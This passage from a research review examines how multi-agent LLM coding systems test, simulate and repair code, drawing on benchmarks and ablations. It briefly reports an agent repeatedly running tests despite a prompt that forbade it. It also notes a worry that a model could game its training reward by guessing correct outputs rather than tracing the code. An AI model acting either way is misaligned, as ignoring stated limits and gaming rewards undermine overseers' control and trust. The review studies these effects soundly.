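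In ChatDev, the review phase raised the share of programs that could run from 74% to 81%, and the testing phase then raised it to 88%. Review reduced the number of programs that could not run by about 27%, and testing reduced the remainder by about 37%. The measure favours testing, though, because it counts only whether a program runs, which is all that ChatDev's smoke test checks.

*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent open model, Qwen3.8-27B, for a much harder job. Its team of agents writes a whole Python library from a requirements document. Several architects propose designs, a chief technical officer picks one, and developers write the files. A QA agent then writes temporary tests based on the requirements and the design, runs them, and sends each failure to the developer who owns the faulty file, for up to three rounds. To grade the result, the researchers run the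 original library's test suite on the new code.

On 24 such tasks, the team's code passed an average of 55.0% of the library's tests. Without the QA agent's testing and the repairs that follow from it, the pass rate was 7.2 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.1). Of the eight design changes Wang and colleagues tried on these tasks, this one lowered the pass rate most, and it was the only one whose effect remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. On a separate benchmark that measures how closely the code's structure resembles the original's, removing QA lowered the score of 55.9 by 4.6 points.

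As with MetaGPT, the comparison removed the test results and the repairs together. No version had the QA agent read the code and request repairs without running anything. Part of the gain may also come from extra computing time. When Wang and colleagues gave CodeS, a simpler system, about as much computing time as CodeTeam, its score on the full set of 104 tasks rose from 43.3% to 46.1%, compared with 48.2% for CodeTeam.

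Libraries that the QA agent accepted were better on average than those it rejected, passing 55.2% of the original tests compared with 40.0%. But none of the 520 runs produced a library that passed every test, so by that standard all 282 acceptances were false passes. Actually running the tests improved the code here, but it didn't make the QA agent's approval reliable.

### The test result or the second attempt?

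A failing test gives the coder both information about what went wrong and another try. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a placebo, as in drug trials, to separate the effects of the two. The study tested three small coding models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It covered 290 model-task pairs in which the model had already failed the task eight times.

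For each pair, the model got four more attempts under each of five conditions. It might see its best failed program so far, up to six of the tests that this program had failed, both, or neither. The placebo was a list of general statements about requirements, with as many bullet points as there were failed tests. For the function `second`, a failed test would show that [5, 5, 3] should give 5, while a placebo line might just recommend handling every valid input. A pair counted as solved if at least one of the four programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests:

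| What the model saw besides the task | Pairs solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Failed program and failed tests | 26 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The comparison between failed tests and placebo is the most tightly controlled. In both conditions, the model saw the same program, the same request for a corrected solution, and a list of the same length. It solved 22 pairs with the failed tests that it didn't solve with the placebo, and 7 with the placebo that it didn't solve with the failed tests. This is fairly good evidence that the information in failed tests can help, beyond the benefit of another attempt. It isn't conclusive, because the result went the other way in a small separate sample of 60 pairs.

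But the models did just as well when they started again with no information about the failure. Seeing the failed program seems to have held them back, perhaps because they stayed too close to it, and seeing the failed tests only made up for this. İşcan also tried several kinds of more elaborate feedback on programs that had nearly passed. The two most promising, the near-miss program itself and a record of what happened when it ran, did no better than a placebo. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite the study to support the point that feedback is valuable because a failing test refutes the program, but they don't mention that fresh attempts solved just as many tasks.

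The tie comes from very small models on tasks that they had repeatedly failed. A larger model can probably make better use of a failed test, so the tie may not hold for the models that most teams use. Still, it shows why experiments should compare a team that runs tests and repairs its code with one that gets the same number of fresh attempts. The experiments on MetaGPT and AgentCoder don't make this comparison.

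Fresh attempts don't remove the need to run tests, either. İşcan gave credit if any of the four programs worked, but a real team would have to find the one that did. The obvious way to choose is to run the visible tests, but a program can pass those and still be wrong. Fresh attempts produced a program that passed the visible tests for 42 pairs, but a program also passed the hidden tests for only 26 of those.

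### What the coder can do with a failure

McAndrews also measured how much small models gain when they can repair their code after a test run. Llama 3.2 3B solved 76.6 HumanEval tasks without repairs and 94.0 with up to three. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a coding model, started much higher and gained less, going from 133.6 to 139.6. The script ran the benchmark's own grading tests, so a team that writes its own tests would probably gain less.

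The repairs worked mainly on crashes. Depending on the combination of models, they fixed 50 to 67% of NameErrors on HumanEval, but only 4 to 24% of AssertionErrors, where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. A NameError message includes the name Python couldn't find, whereas after a wrong answer the model has to work out where the fault is. This may partly explain why ChatDev's smoke test helps despite being crude, since it reports the kind of error that models can fix most easily.

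Ray and Goyal found a similar pattern outside programming, in text adventure games. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 of 50 games when it was told only that a command in its plan was invalid, and 18 when it was also told the exact location and the rejected command. When the feedback also listed commands valid at that point, the model won 35 or 36 games, depending on the format. A failed test can't list valid replacements for a faulty line of code, so feedback on a wrong answer is usually closer to the first two kinds.

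Test runs also protect programs that are already correct. Normally, McAndrews stopped the repairs as soon as a program passed. When the models had to keep revising even after a program passed, Llama broke 33 of the 76 programs it had got right at first, and each round broke more programs than it fixed. Qwen2.5-Coder broke 19 of 132.

A simulated tester protects correct code less well than a test run because it sometimes rejects code that works. In Jin and Chen's study, models that gave only a verdict wrongly rejected about 42% of correct programs. If a coder then broke those programs as often as Llama did, the team would lose about 18% of its correct programs. With the 3.7% false alarm rate from Farrag's closer check and a coder like Qwen2.5-Coder, the loss would be about half a percent. These rough estimates combine different experiments, but they suggest that, for short functions, a good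 current model could protect correct code almost as well as a test run.

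## When can a team do without running its code?

A good current model can judge short functions almost as reliably as a test run can, but in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, only 77% of predictions for long runs were correct even in the best setting. Two lines of research suggest that teams can still sometimes skip test runs on harder work. In one, researchers trained models specifically to simulate programs. In the other, agents repairing real software succeeded nearly as often when they were banned from running tests.

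### A model trained on recorded runs

Coding models normally learn from the text of programs. Meta's researchers also trained their Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter open model described in *CWM*, on recordings of programs running. They executed more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before each line. Take the faulty function from the first section, which should add up the odd numbers in even positions but never checks for odd ones. For the input [30, 13, 24, 321], its recording would look roughly like this:

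| Line about to run | Variables at that moment |
|---|---|
| `picked = lst[::2]` | lst = [30, 13, 24, 321] |
| `return sum(picked)` | lst unchanged, picked = [30, 24] |
| None, the function has finished | Return value 54 |

The model learns to write such a recording from the code and input alone. A simulated tester could write one and then compare the 54 with the expected 0.

To measure the effect of each kind of training data, the researchers trained several smaller models with 8 billion parameters. They tested them on CRUXEval's short functions and on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent gets a real project with a bug report and hidden tests grade its repair. Each row adds one kind of data to the row above:

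| Training data | CRUXEval outputs predicted | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mix | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Plus code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Plus recorded runs | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Plus recorded agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The recorded runs made the model far better at predicting outputs but no better at repairing software. Its repair score fell from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one task out of 500. Repair did improve with the last kind of data, sessions in which an agent edited a project, ran commands and saw the results. Simulation could still be useful for repair, and this test may not have shown it because an agent on SWE-bench can normally run the code and may have had little use for its predictions.

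The recordings also have practical limits. When Rahmani had the full-size model simulate HumanEval programs, 4.1% of the simulations hit an 8,000-token limit before finishing. In long runs that only shuffled values among variables, the model's main mistake was miscopying the next line of the program, so that it then simulated a different program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the model still got 90% of the final states right after 128 steps.

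### Simulating the given tests

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, used simulation to improve the programs that a model submits. They trained their models as follows:

1. They recorded runs of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 solutions to programming contest problems.
2. Another language model rewrote each recording as an explanation in plain English. They discarded explanations that ended with the wrong output.
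3. They trained the model to produce these explanations.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model received a program and an input, reasoned about them, and predicted what the program would print. It earned a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

Plain English lets the model summarise a long loop instead of listing every step. In most experiments, the last stage also included writing solutions to contest problems, so that a single model could play both coder and tester. The table shows how often models correctly predicted the output of their own contest programs. DMC and LCB-IO are two collections of contest problems:

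| Model | DMC | LCB-IO |
|---|---|---|
| Code World Model as Meta released it | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Code World Model trained to solve and predict | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| Code World Model trained only to predict | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to solve and predict | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained only to predict | 74.6% | 80.1% |

The reinforcement learning stage used only correct programs, which is worrying because a model could have earned its reward by working out what a correct program would print. Weaker models tend to do this with faulty code. Maimon and colleagues reduce the risk by showing the model only the program and the input during simulation, without the problem statement or the expected output. Some of the test programs were faulty, but the accuracy figures don't separate them from the correct ones.

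The simplest use of these predictions is to choose among several candidate programs. The model writes a set S of candidates for one problem. The problem comes with a set T of given tests, each with an input x and an expected output y. The model then submits

Best(S) = argmax over s in S of Σ 1[M(s, x) = y]

Here M(s, x) is the output the model predicts for program s on input x. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the prediction matches the expected output and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all tests in T. The model therefore submits the program predicted to pass the most tests, and breaks ties at random.

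Suppose the candidates are the two versions of `second` from earlier, and the tests expect 7 for [4, 9, 7] and 5 for [5, 5, 3]. If the model predicts the outputs accurately, the faulty version scores 1 and the correct one scores 2. If it overlooks the effect of `set` and predicts 5 for both versions on the second test, they tie, and the model has a 50% chance of submitting the faulty one.

The paper's introduction reports that choosing this way improved results by up to 5.5 percentage points, but its results section reports gains of 2 to 8 points over submitting a single program. Selection helps because models often submit programs that fail the given tests, even though those tests are in the prompt. On DMC, 56.3% of Qwen3-32B's programs passed the given tests, but at least one of ten programs passed in 79.0% of cases. Selecting by real test runs worked better still, by a small margin for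 the Code World Model and a larger one for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Repair from predicted outputs

The second use is closer to a team of coder and tester. The model writes a program and predicts its output for each given test. It then receives the input, the expected output and the prediction, and either submits the program or rewrites it, up to ten programs in total.

In one example, the task is to decide whether typing one string can produce another if the typist may press Backspace in place of any letter. Pressing Backspace on an empty screen does nothing. The model's first program didn't allow for this case, so every key press changed the text's length by one. After the five presses for "ababa", the text would always have an odd length and could never be "ba". The model predicted NO for this test, compared this with the expected answer, YES, and found the missing case.

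The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the hidden tests by versions of the Code World Model:

| Version | DMC | LCB-IO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to solve, no repairs | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Trained to solve and predict, repairs from predicted outputs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Same model, repairs from real outputs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Repairs based on predictions improved on the version trained only to solve by about half as much as repairs based on real test runs. On DMC, the model's first programs were right only 57.8% of the time, so learning to predict seems to have made it a slightly worse coder. The repairs more than made up for this, fixing 10.4% of all submissions and breaking 5.0%. The broken programs were about one in twelve of those that had been right at first.

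Without the special training, the same procedure lowered Qwen3-32B's scores from 44.7% to 34.1% on DMC and from 58.6% to 38.5% on LCB-IO. Maimon and colleagues found that untrained models predicted outputs badly and ignored the feedback. A designer therefore can't get these gains just by telling an ordinary model to simulate the tests.

Every contest problem came with one to four examples that included the expected outputs, so the models only had to predict what their programs would print, not decide what the right answers were. The results therefore support simulating given tests, but they provide little evidence about a tester that has to invent its own. The tester in the original team had to invent any tests it used.

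The method also works only on single-file programs and struggles with calculations such as multiplying large numbers. *SWE-World* (2026) extends the idea to whole software projects. An agent reads and edits real files, but when it tries to run something, a trained model predicts the output. A second model acts as the test runner, writing a test report and deciding whether the final repair passes. This is ambitious, because models without such training do poorly on real projects. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, asked models to predict test results, errors, memory use and running time for projects in SWE-bench Verified. All of them, including leading models, did only modestly well and were inconsistent.

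### Repairing real projects without test runs

An agent may not need to predict exact outputs if it can find and fix a bug by reading the code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Run or Not to Run* with three agents on 200 repair tasks, the first 100 each from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex used GPT-5.2, and OpenCode used the much weaker open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted every task under five settings, for 3,000 attempts in total.

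At one extreme, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts. At the other, it could run whatever it liked. In between were budgets of one and three test runs, and a setting with unlimited runs but a reminder that they cost something. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Agent and benchmark | No runs | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
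| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Claude Code and Codex scored on average only 1.25 points higher with unlimited execution than with none. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and took about half as long. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and under 1% fewer on Verified, since it ran fewer tests to begin with.

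Lin and colleagues looked for reasons in the agents' logs. One was that the agents could usually find the right file by reading. Among tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without execution, it edited at least one correct file in over 97% of cases either way. That is nearly inevitable, because a successful repair usually has to change the right file, so the tasks it failed both ways are more informative. In those, it found a correct file in 85.7% of cases with execution and 84.5% without. Claude Code often ran code to reproduce a bug before editing, but only about half of those runs gave it a useful clue to the bug's location.

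Second, Claude Code and Codex made only one edit in most repairs (54% to 66%, depending on the agent and the setting). If that edit was right, a later test could only confirm it.

Third, when a repair was wrong, the agent's own tests often failed to show it. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution, and on which it had tested its repair. At least one test run passed on 65 of 80 such tasks for Claude Code and on all 52 for Codex, yet the official tests rejected the repairs. These counts need some caution because they come from totals of 84 and 55 failed tasks, while another table in the paper lists 58 and 48. The passing run also may not have been the agent's last. Even so, passing tests gave these agents little assurance that a repair was correct.

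OpenCode rarely got that far. Its own tests passed at least once on only 10 of the 90 failed tasks where it ran any.

### How far to trust the small gap

The gap between no execution and unlimited execution was not statistically significant for any agent, but this doesn't show that execution makes no difference. The significance test uses only tasks that an agent solved in one setting and failed in the other. Claude Code had 15 such tasks on Verified, nine solved only with unlimited execution and six solved only without execution. A significant result would have required a split of at least 12 to 3, a gap of nine points, so the test could easily miss a real benefit of three or four points.

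Pooling the results for Claude Code and Codex gives a better estimate. Out of 400 comparisons, the agents succeeded only with execution in 21 and only without it in 16. If the comparisons were independent, a rough 95% interval for the benefit of execution would run from −1.7 to 4.2 points. The true interval is somewhat wider, because both agents worked on the same tasks. When Lin and colleagues tested for a difference of more than five points in either direction, they could rule it out only for Codex on Verified.

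Claude Code also tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task despite the ban. Over two thirds of these attempts got as far as running tests, even though the projects' dependencies were supposed to be missing, and in roughly half of the attempts Claude Code learned whether something passed or failed. When Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands themselves, it solved 63 of the Verified tasks, compared with 67 with unlimited execution. Codex obeyed the ban almost perfectly, so the small gaps between its results with and without execution are better evidence that a strong agent can do without tests.

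The results for OpenCode are harder to interpret. It solved 20 of the 200 tasks with no execution, did equally well with unlimited execution, and solved 31 with a budget of one run. It largely ignored that budget, attempting 11 to 13 test runs per task. Lin and colleagues suggest that in the unlimited setting, test output filled the model's limited context, and OpenCode often failed to produce a repair. But it attempted about as many runs under the one-run budget, so this can't be the whole explanation. Still, the higher score with the one-run prompt suggests that a weaker model may benefit from test runs under the right prompt.

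Memorisation is another concern, because SWE-bench consists of real bugs with public fixes, and an agent that has memorised a fix doesn't need to test it. Lin and colleagues compared the repairs that agents produced with and without running code. The repairs were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, so the agents were not simply reproducing stored text. But a model can memorise the idea behind a fix and write it differently each time.

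They also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This is only weak evidence that the model hadn't seen the fixes, because the benchmark is a selection from an older one, and the fixes were public before the older one came out. OpenCode also solved so few tasks that a benefit from execution would be hard to see. An experiment with bugs reported after the models' training would be more convincing.

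Other evidence points in the same direction. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examined 3,000 attempts by six models on SWE-bench Verified. The models differed widely in how often they wrote and ran tests, but those that tested more didn't consistently solve more tasks. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged testing changed success rates in that study by at most 2.6 points, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). In these experiments, the agent chose whether to write tests. A controlling script that requires a test run before accepting a repair might have a larger effect.

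### When a test run is worth its cost

Sometimes a team has to do without running its code. Running a project's tests requires a working environment, and a company that repairs many projects has to maintain one for each. Unfinished code may not run at all. Some jobs are also very slow, such as the machine learning tasks Maimon and colleagues mention, in which a run can take up to nine hours. In these cases, a trained simulator or a careful reader can at least catch some faults before a real run.

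Simulating a short function with given tests makes little sense if a sandbox is available. The Code World Model wrote 497 tokens on average to trace one CRUXEval function, and 1,164 when it reasoned in ordinary language. Python would run the same function almost instantly and give the exact answer. Trained simulators also still depend on execution, since their training data comes from millions of real runs.

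Repairing a large project is an intermediate case. On the 100 Verified tasks, Claude Code solved three more tasks with execution than without it, but used about 16.7 million tokens instead of 6.3 million, or about 3.5 million extra tokens for each additional repair. The extra tokens may be worthwhile if a wrong repair would reach customers, but not if a developer will run the full tests before accepting it anyway. The estimate is very uncertain because the three extra repairs could be due to chance.

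Test runs seem to help more in choosing among several repairs than in improving a single one. With one attempt per task, the Code World Model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Submitting the most common of several repairs, without running anything, raised this to 58.4%. When the researchers generated 16 repairs and chose among them by running the project's existing tests and new ones that the model wrote, the score reached 65.8%.

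*ExecCritic* (2026) gave repair agents a fixed set of tests that a separate agent had written. Strong tests improved the repairs, but weak ones could make them worse. If a team can only produce weak tests, it may do better to let a strong model read the code and submit its first repair. A team that is given reliable tests and a working environment rarely has a good reason to accept a program without running the tests at least once.

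## What can a real test run still miss?

Running a program on an input shows what the program returns, but not whether the expected output is right or whether the input could reveal a fault. A language model that writes the tests can get both the expected output and the choice of input wrong. Many of the failed repairs by Claude Code and Codex passed the agents' own tests, and correct programs can also fail such tests.

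### How often the expected output is wrong

Huang and colleagues checked AgentCoder's tests by running them on the benchmarks' reference solutions. They counted a test as correct if the reference solution passed it. The accuracy, in percent, was:

| Source of the tests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder, GPT-4 | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| MetaGPT, GPT-4 | 79.3 | 84.4 |
| AgentCoder, GPT-3.5 | 87.8 | 89.9 |
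| CodeCoT | 67.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 47.0 | 57.2 |

The paper doesn't say whether these are percentages of single tests or of tasks, but they are probably percentages of tasks for which every test was right. All six HumanEval accuracies in the paper match whole numbers of tasks out of 164 (89.6% is 147 tasks), and the odds of that happening by chance are about 1 in 50,000. The script in the appendix also gives each task a single pass or fail for all its tests. On this reading, AgentCoder with GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong test for 17 of the 164 tasks. If 89.6% is instead the share of single tests that are right, and errors are independent, all five tests in a set are right only 58% of the time (0.896⁵).

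That would be a remarkably good result, because stronger models later did much worse. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, asked four models to write ten tests for each HumanEval task from its description. They reported accuracy both for single expected outputs and for whole sets. The last column below shows how many sets would be fully correct if errors were independent:

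| Model | Single outputs right | All ten right | All ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 59.2% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1% | 56.7% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.7% | 49.4% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.9% | 44.5% | 19% |

The errors evidently cluster by task, perhaps because a model that misreads a task gets several of the tests for it wrong. Even so, GPT-4o wrote at least one wrong test for about four tasks in ten. When it was asked for twenty tests per task instead of ten, the share of tasks with no wrong tests fell to 48.2%.

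When a model writes a wrong test, the mistake is usually in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) examined the wrong tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for HumanEval and found that the expected output was at fault in 89% of them and the input in 11%. This makes sense because it is easy to write an input, such as a list of numbers, but giving the right output for it means solving the task by hand.

### What a wrong test does to correct code

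One HumanEval task asks for the largest index at which a list's element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. The list contains no duplicates. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, which searches from the end. With its variables renamed, it reads:

```python
def can_arrange(nums):
    for k in range(len(nums) - 1, 0, -1):
        if nums[k] < nums[k - 1]:
            return k
    return -1
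```

It also wrote a test that expects 1 for [5, 4, 3, 2, 1]. The right answer is 4, which the program returned. Given the failed test, GPT-4o treated the expected output as correct and rewrote the loop to search from the start. The new program returns the first index where the value drops, not the last, so it passes the wrong test and no longer solves the task. It still passes both examples in the task description, [1, 2, 4, 3, 5] and [1, 2, 3], because neither has more than one drop.

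Chen, Tao and colleagues measured how such repairs affect scores. Each model had up to two rounds of repair, with different kinds of feedback. "Full details" means the input, the expected output and the actual output of a failed test, while "verdict only" means being told that the program is wrong. In the last column, the model saw how the variables changed during a run on its own test input, but no expected output. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval+:

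| Model | No repair | Benchmark's tests, full details | Own tests, full details | Own tests, verdict only | Own inputs, variables only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 82.3 |

Every model did better with the benchmark's tests and worse with tests it wrote itself. Claude lost 16 tasks when it saw the full details of its test results. A pass-or-fail verdict did less harm, presumably because it contains no wrong answer for the model to copy into its program. On MBPP+, only GPT-4o did no worse after two rounds with its own tests.

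The researchers attribute this to what they call bias, a mismatch between a program's results on the self-written tests and its actual correctness. On HumanEval, about 38% of GPT-4o's correct programs failed its own tests, and about 20% of its faulty ones passed. Because most of its programs were correct, over three quarters of the failures were false alarms.

A tester that runs such tests can therefore be less reliable than one that only reads the code. The small 2026 models in Farrag's study rejected under 4% of correct programs when they only gave a verdict. Those models were about two years newer and judged different programs, so the comparison is rough.

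The tests were even worse on LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder contest problems, where they rejected about 70% of GPT-4o's correct programs. Yet repairs based on the pass/fail verdict alone raised GPT-4o's score from 46.0 to 49.1. More than half of its first programs were faulty, so most rejections were correct. The other three models didn't improve overall.

This may help explain why AgentCoder gained so much from running its own tests. GPT-3.5 alone had failed 39% of the HumanEval tasks, so there were more faults to find. But self-written tests lowered CodeSim's score, and the later evidence also suggests that a team with a capable coder should be wary of changing a program just because it failed a test the model wrote.

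Showing the model its variables without an expected output avoids the wrong answers. In the example above, GPT-4o went through the run step by step and kept its correct program. But after two rounds, all four models had improved on LiveCodeBench by at most 1.6 points, and Claude still lost a little on HumanEval+.

### When the code and the tests share a mistake

A wrong test that fails a correct program at least shows that the two disagree. If the test and the program contain the same mistake, the program passes. This is most likely when one model writes both, as with the test that expects `second` to return 3 for [5, 5, 3].

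Huang and colleagues compared AgentCoder's separate agents with a single GPT-3.5 agent that wrote the code and then the tests in the same conversation:

| | One agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, HumanEval | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| Test accuracy, MBPP | 51.8% | 89.9% |
| Pass@1, HumanEval | 71.3% | 79.9% |

The separate agents solved 14 more HumanEval tasks than the single agent. The comparison doesn't show whether the single agent's tests inherited flaws from its code or were worse in general, because test accuracy counts a wrong test the same way whether or not it agrees with the program. Separate agents can still make the same mistake, as when both of AgentCoder's agents misread "closer than".

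To find shared mistakes directly, researchers can look for tests that a faulty program passes and a correct one fails. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call these fault-enforcing tests in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They planted small faults in 145 past code changes from three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, that the projects' own tests didn't catch. They then gave a language model the code before and after each change, including the planted fault, and had it write tests for the new version.

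Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others couldn't distinguish the faulty version from the correct one. The method favours fault-enforcing tests, because the model could revise a test for up to six turns until it passed on the faulty code. This is realistic, since common test-writing tools do the same. But the percentages don't apply to a team like AgentCoder, where the test designer never sees the code and doesn't revise its tests.

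Fault-enforcing tests can also mislead developers later. After several more changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still enforced their fault. A developer who fixes the fault will see the test fail and may think the fix broke something.

### When the inputs don't reach the fault

A test with the right expected output still misses a fault that its input doesn't trigger. Researchers usually judge inputs by line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Full branch coverage is stricter because it requires each condition to come out both true and false.

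AgentCoder's tests covered 87.5% of the lines in HumanEval's reference solutions with GPT-3.5 and 91.7% with GPT-4. But a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. The two examples for `can_arrange` run every line and take every branch of both GPT-4o's correct program and its broken one, yet both programs pass.

Mutation testing checks more directly whether tests notice faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch. Here are three possible mutants of the correct `can_arrange`:

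| Change | Do the two examples catch it? |
|---|---|
| `return -1` becomes `return 1` | Yes, because [1, 2, 3] now gives 1 |
| The loop stops one step earlier, so it never checks index 1 | No, this needs a list such as [2, 1, 3] |
| `<` becomes `<=` | No, and no valid test could, because the list has no duplicates |

The third mutant behaves exactly like the original, so it shouldn't count. The examples catch one of the other two and score 50%, despite full coverage. No tool can identify every mutant that behaves like the original, so scores are often somewhat too low.

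*Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used both measures to evaluate TestAgent, a team of agents that only writes tests. A planner lists the normal, boundary and exceptional cases to cover, and a generator writes and runs the tests. A test reviewer then receives the results, including coverage and mutation scores, which the reviewers in ChatDev and MACGen don't have. It can accept a test, discard it, send it back for changes or ask for new cases.

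The researchers ran TestAgent with GPT-4o on 1,454 methods from six Java projects. They compared it with EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests without a language model, and HITS, which has a language model write tests for one slice of a method at a time:

| Method | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 82.11% | 43.59% |
| HITS | 82.39% | 63.14% |
| TestAgent without its test reviewer | 88.53% | 77.58% |
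| TestAgent | 92.34% | 83.69% |

EvoSuite and HITS covered almost the same share of lines, but HITS caught far more of the planted faults, a difference that coverage alone would not show. Removing TestAgent's reviewer lowered coverage by 3.8 points and mutation score by 6.1 points. The paper's text gives the drop in mutation score as 8.09%, which doesn't match its table. These results come from a single run. Zhang and colleagues note that the version without a reviewer is a good compromise if cost matters.

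A high mutation score shows that the tests detect changes to the current program, but the program and the tests' expected outputs may still be wrong. TestAgent therefore has a separate procedure for failing tests. If the generator flags the code rather than the test as the likely cause, three other language models examine the failure, and the test counts as evidence of a bug only if all three agree.

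Two of the paper's authors reviewed 167 suspected bugs found this way and confirmed 154. But 70% of the confirmed bugs involved invalid or exceptional inputs, and only 19% were failures to do what the program was meant to do. Whether a program should reject a strange input is often a matter of opinion. Dong and colleagues' tester, for example, caused errors by recommending input checks that the task didn't require.

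Planted faults may also differ from the mistakes models make. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 73,785 faulty programs written by five language models. Almost any test would expose 43,272 of them, so the researchers set those aside and selected 6,066 especially difficult ones from the rest. They then drew sets of model-written tests that reached the highest available line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

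A test triggers a fault when its input makes the faulty program return something different from the correct one, and detects the fault when it also reports a failure. On average, the test sets chosen for line coverage triggered 32.9% of the difficult faults, those chosen for branch coverage 38.9%, and those chosen for mutation score 32.2%, but each detected only about 1% to 2%. The expected outputs almost never flagged the faults because the models had written the tests for faulty code and tended to treat its behaviour as correct. Better inputs would have made little difference without better expected outputs.

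### Keeping the tests independent of the code

Hamidi and colleagues tried writing the expected outputs from the requirement, without showing the model the code. On their difficult faults, this improved detection by only about 6.6% on average.

Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Black-Box Testing*, had more success on ordinary HumanEval tasks. They had Nemotron 3 Nano, an open Nvidia model, write tests from only the function signatures and descriptions, then ran those tests on the reference solutions. With a plain prompt, 62.2% of the tests passed. Adding two worked examples raised this to 91.1%, and adding rules on topics such as boundary cases and numerical precision raised it to 97.0%.

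Some of that improvement may be due to format. The plain prompt's tests covered only 68% of the lines in these short functions, which suggests some sets of tests didn't run at all. The model may also have memorised solutions to these tasks. Still, a careful prompt seems to matter a lot, and teams of agents using the same rules were no more accurate than a single agent. Arnaudo and colleagues list AgentCoder's 87.8% alongside their own results, but their figures are percentages of tests, while AgentCoder's is probably a percentage of tasks. They also attribute that score to GPT-4 Turbo, but it came from GPT-3.5.

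Results on real software are less consistent. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Nasir U., 2026) tested whether models could predict the right outcomes for real bugs from written requirements alone. The predictions agreed more with the requirements than with the buggy programs, as they should, but accuracy varied a lot between bugs and between models. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, recommends checking expected outputs against the specification or asking the developers.

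Another approach is to generate many programs and tests and look for agreement between them. CodeT, from 2022, runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, then submits a program from the highest-scoring group.

Suppose six versions of `can_arrange` return the largest index and two return the smallest. Five tests accept both kinds, three correctly require the largest index, and one wrongly requires the smallest. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. The first group scores 6 × 8 = 48 and the second 2 × 6 = 12, so CodeT picks a correct program despite the wrong test. In the results Huang and colleagues collected, CodeT raised Codex's HumanEval score from 47.0 to 65.8. But if most of the programs and tests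 misread the task in the same way, CodeT picks a wrong program.

Using two different models should make a shared misreading less likely. *DebateCoder* (Chen, Du et al., 2025) has Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini compete on contest problems. Each model writes a program and repairs it using the problem's sample tests, then reads the other's program and writes an input that might break it. A script runs both programs on that input, and each model compares the code and the outputs before revising its own program. The models don't have to write an expected output in advance, but they still have to judge which of two conflicting outputs is right.

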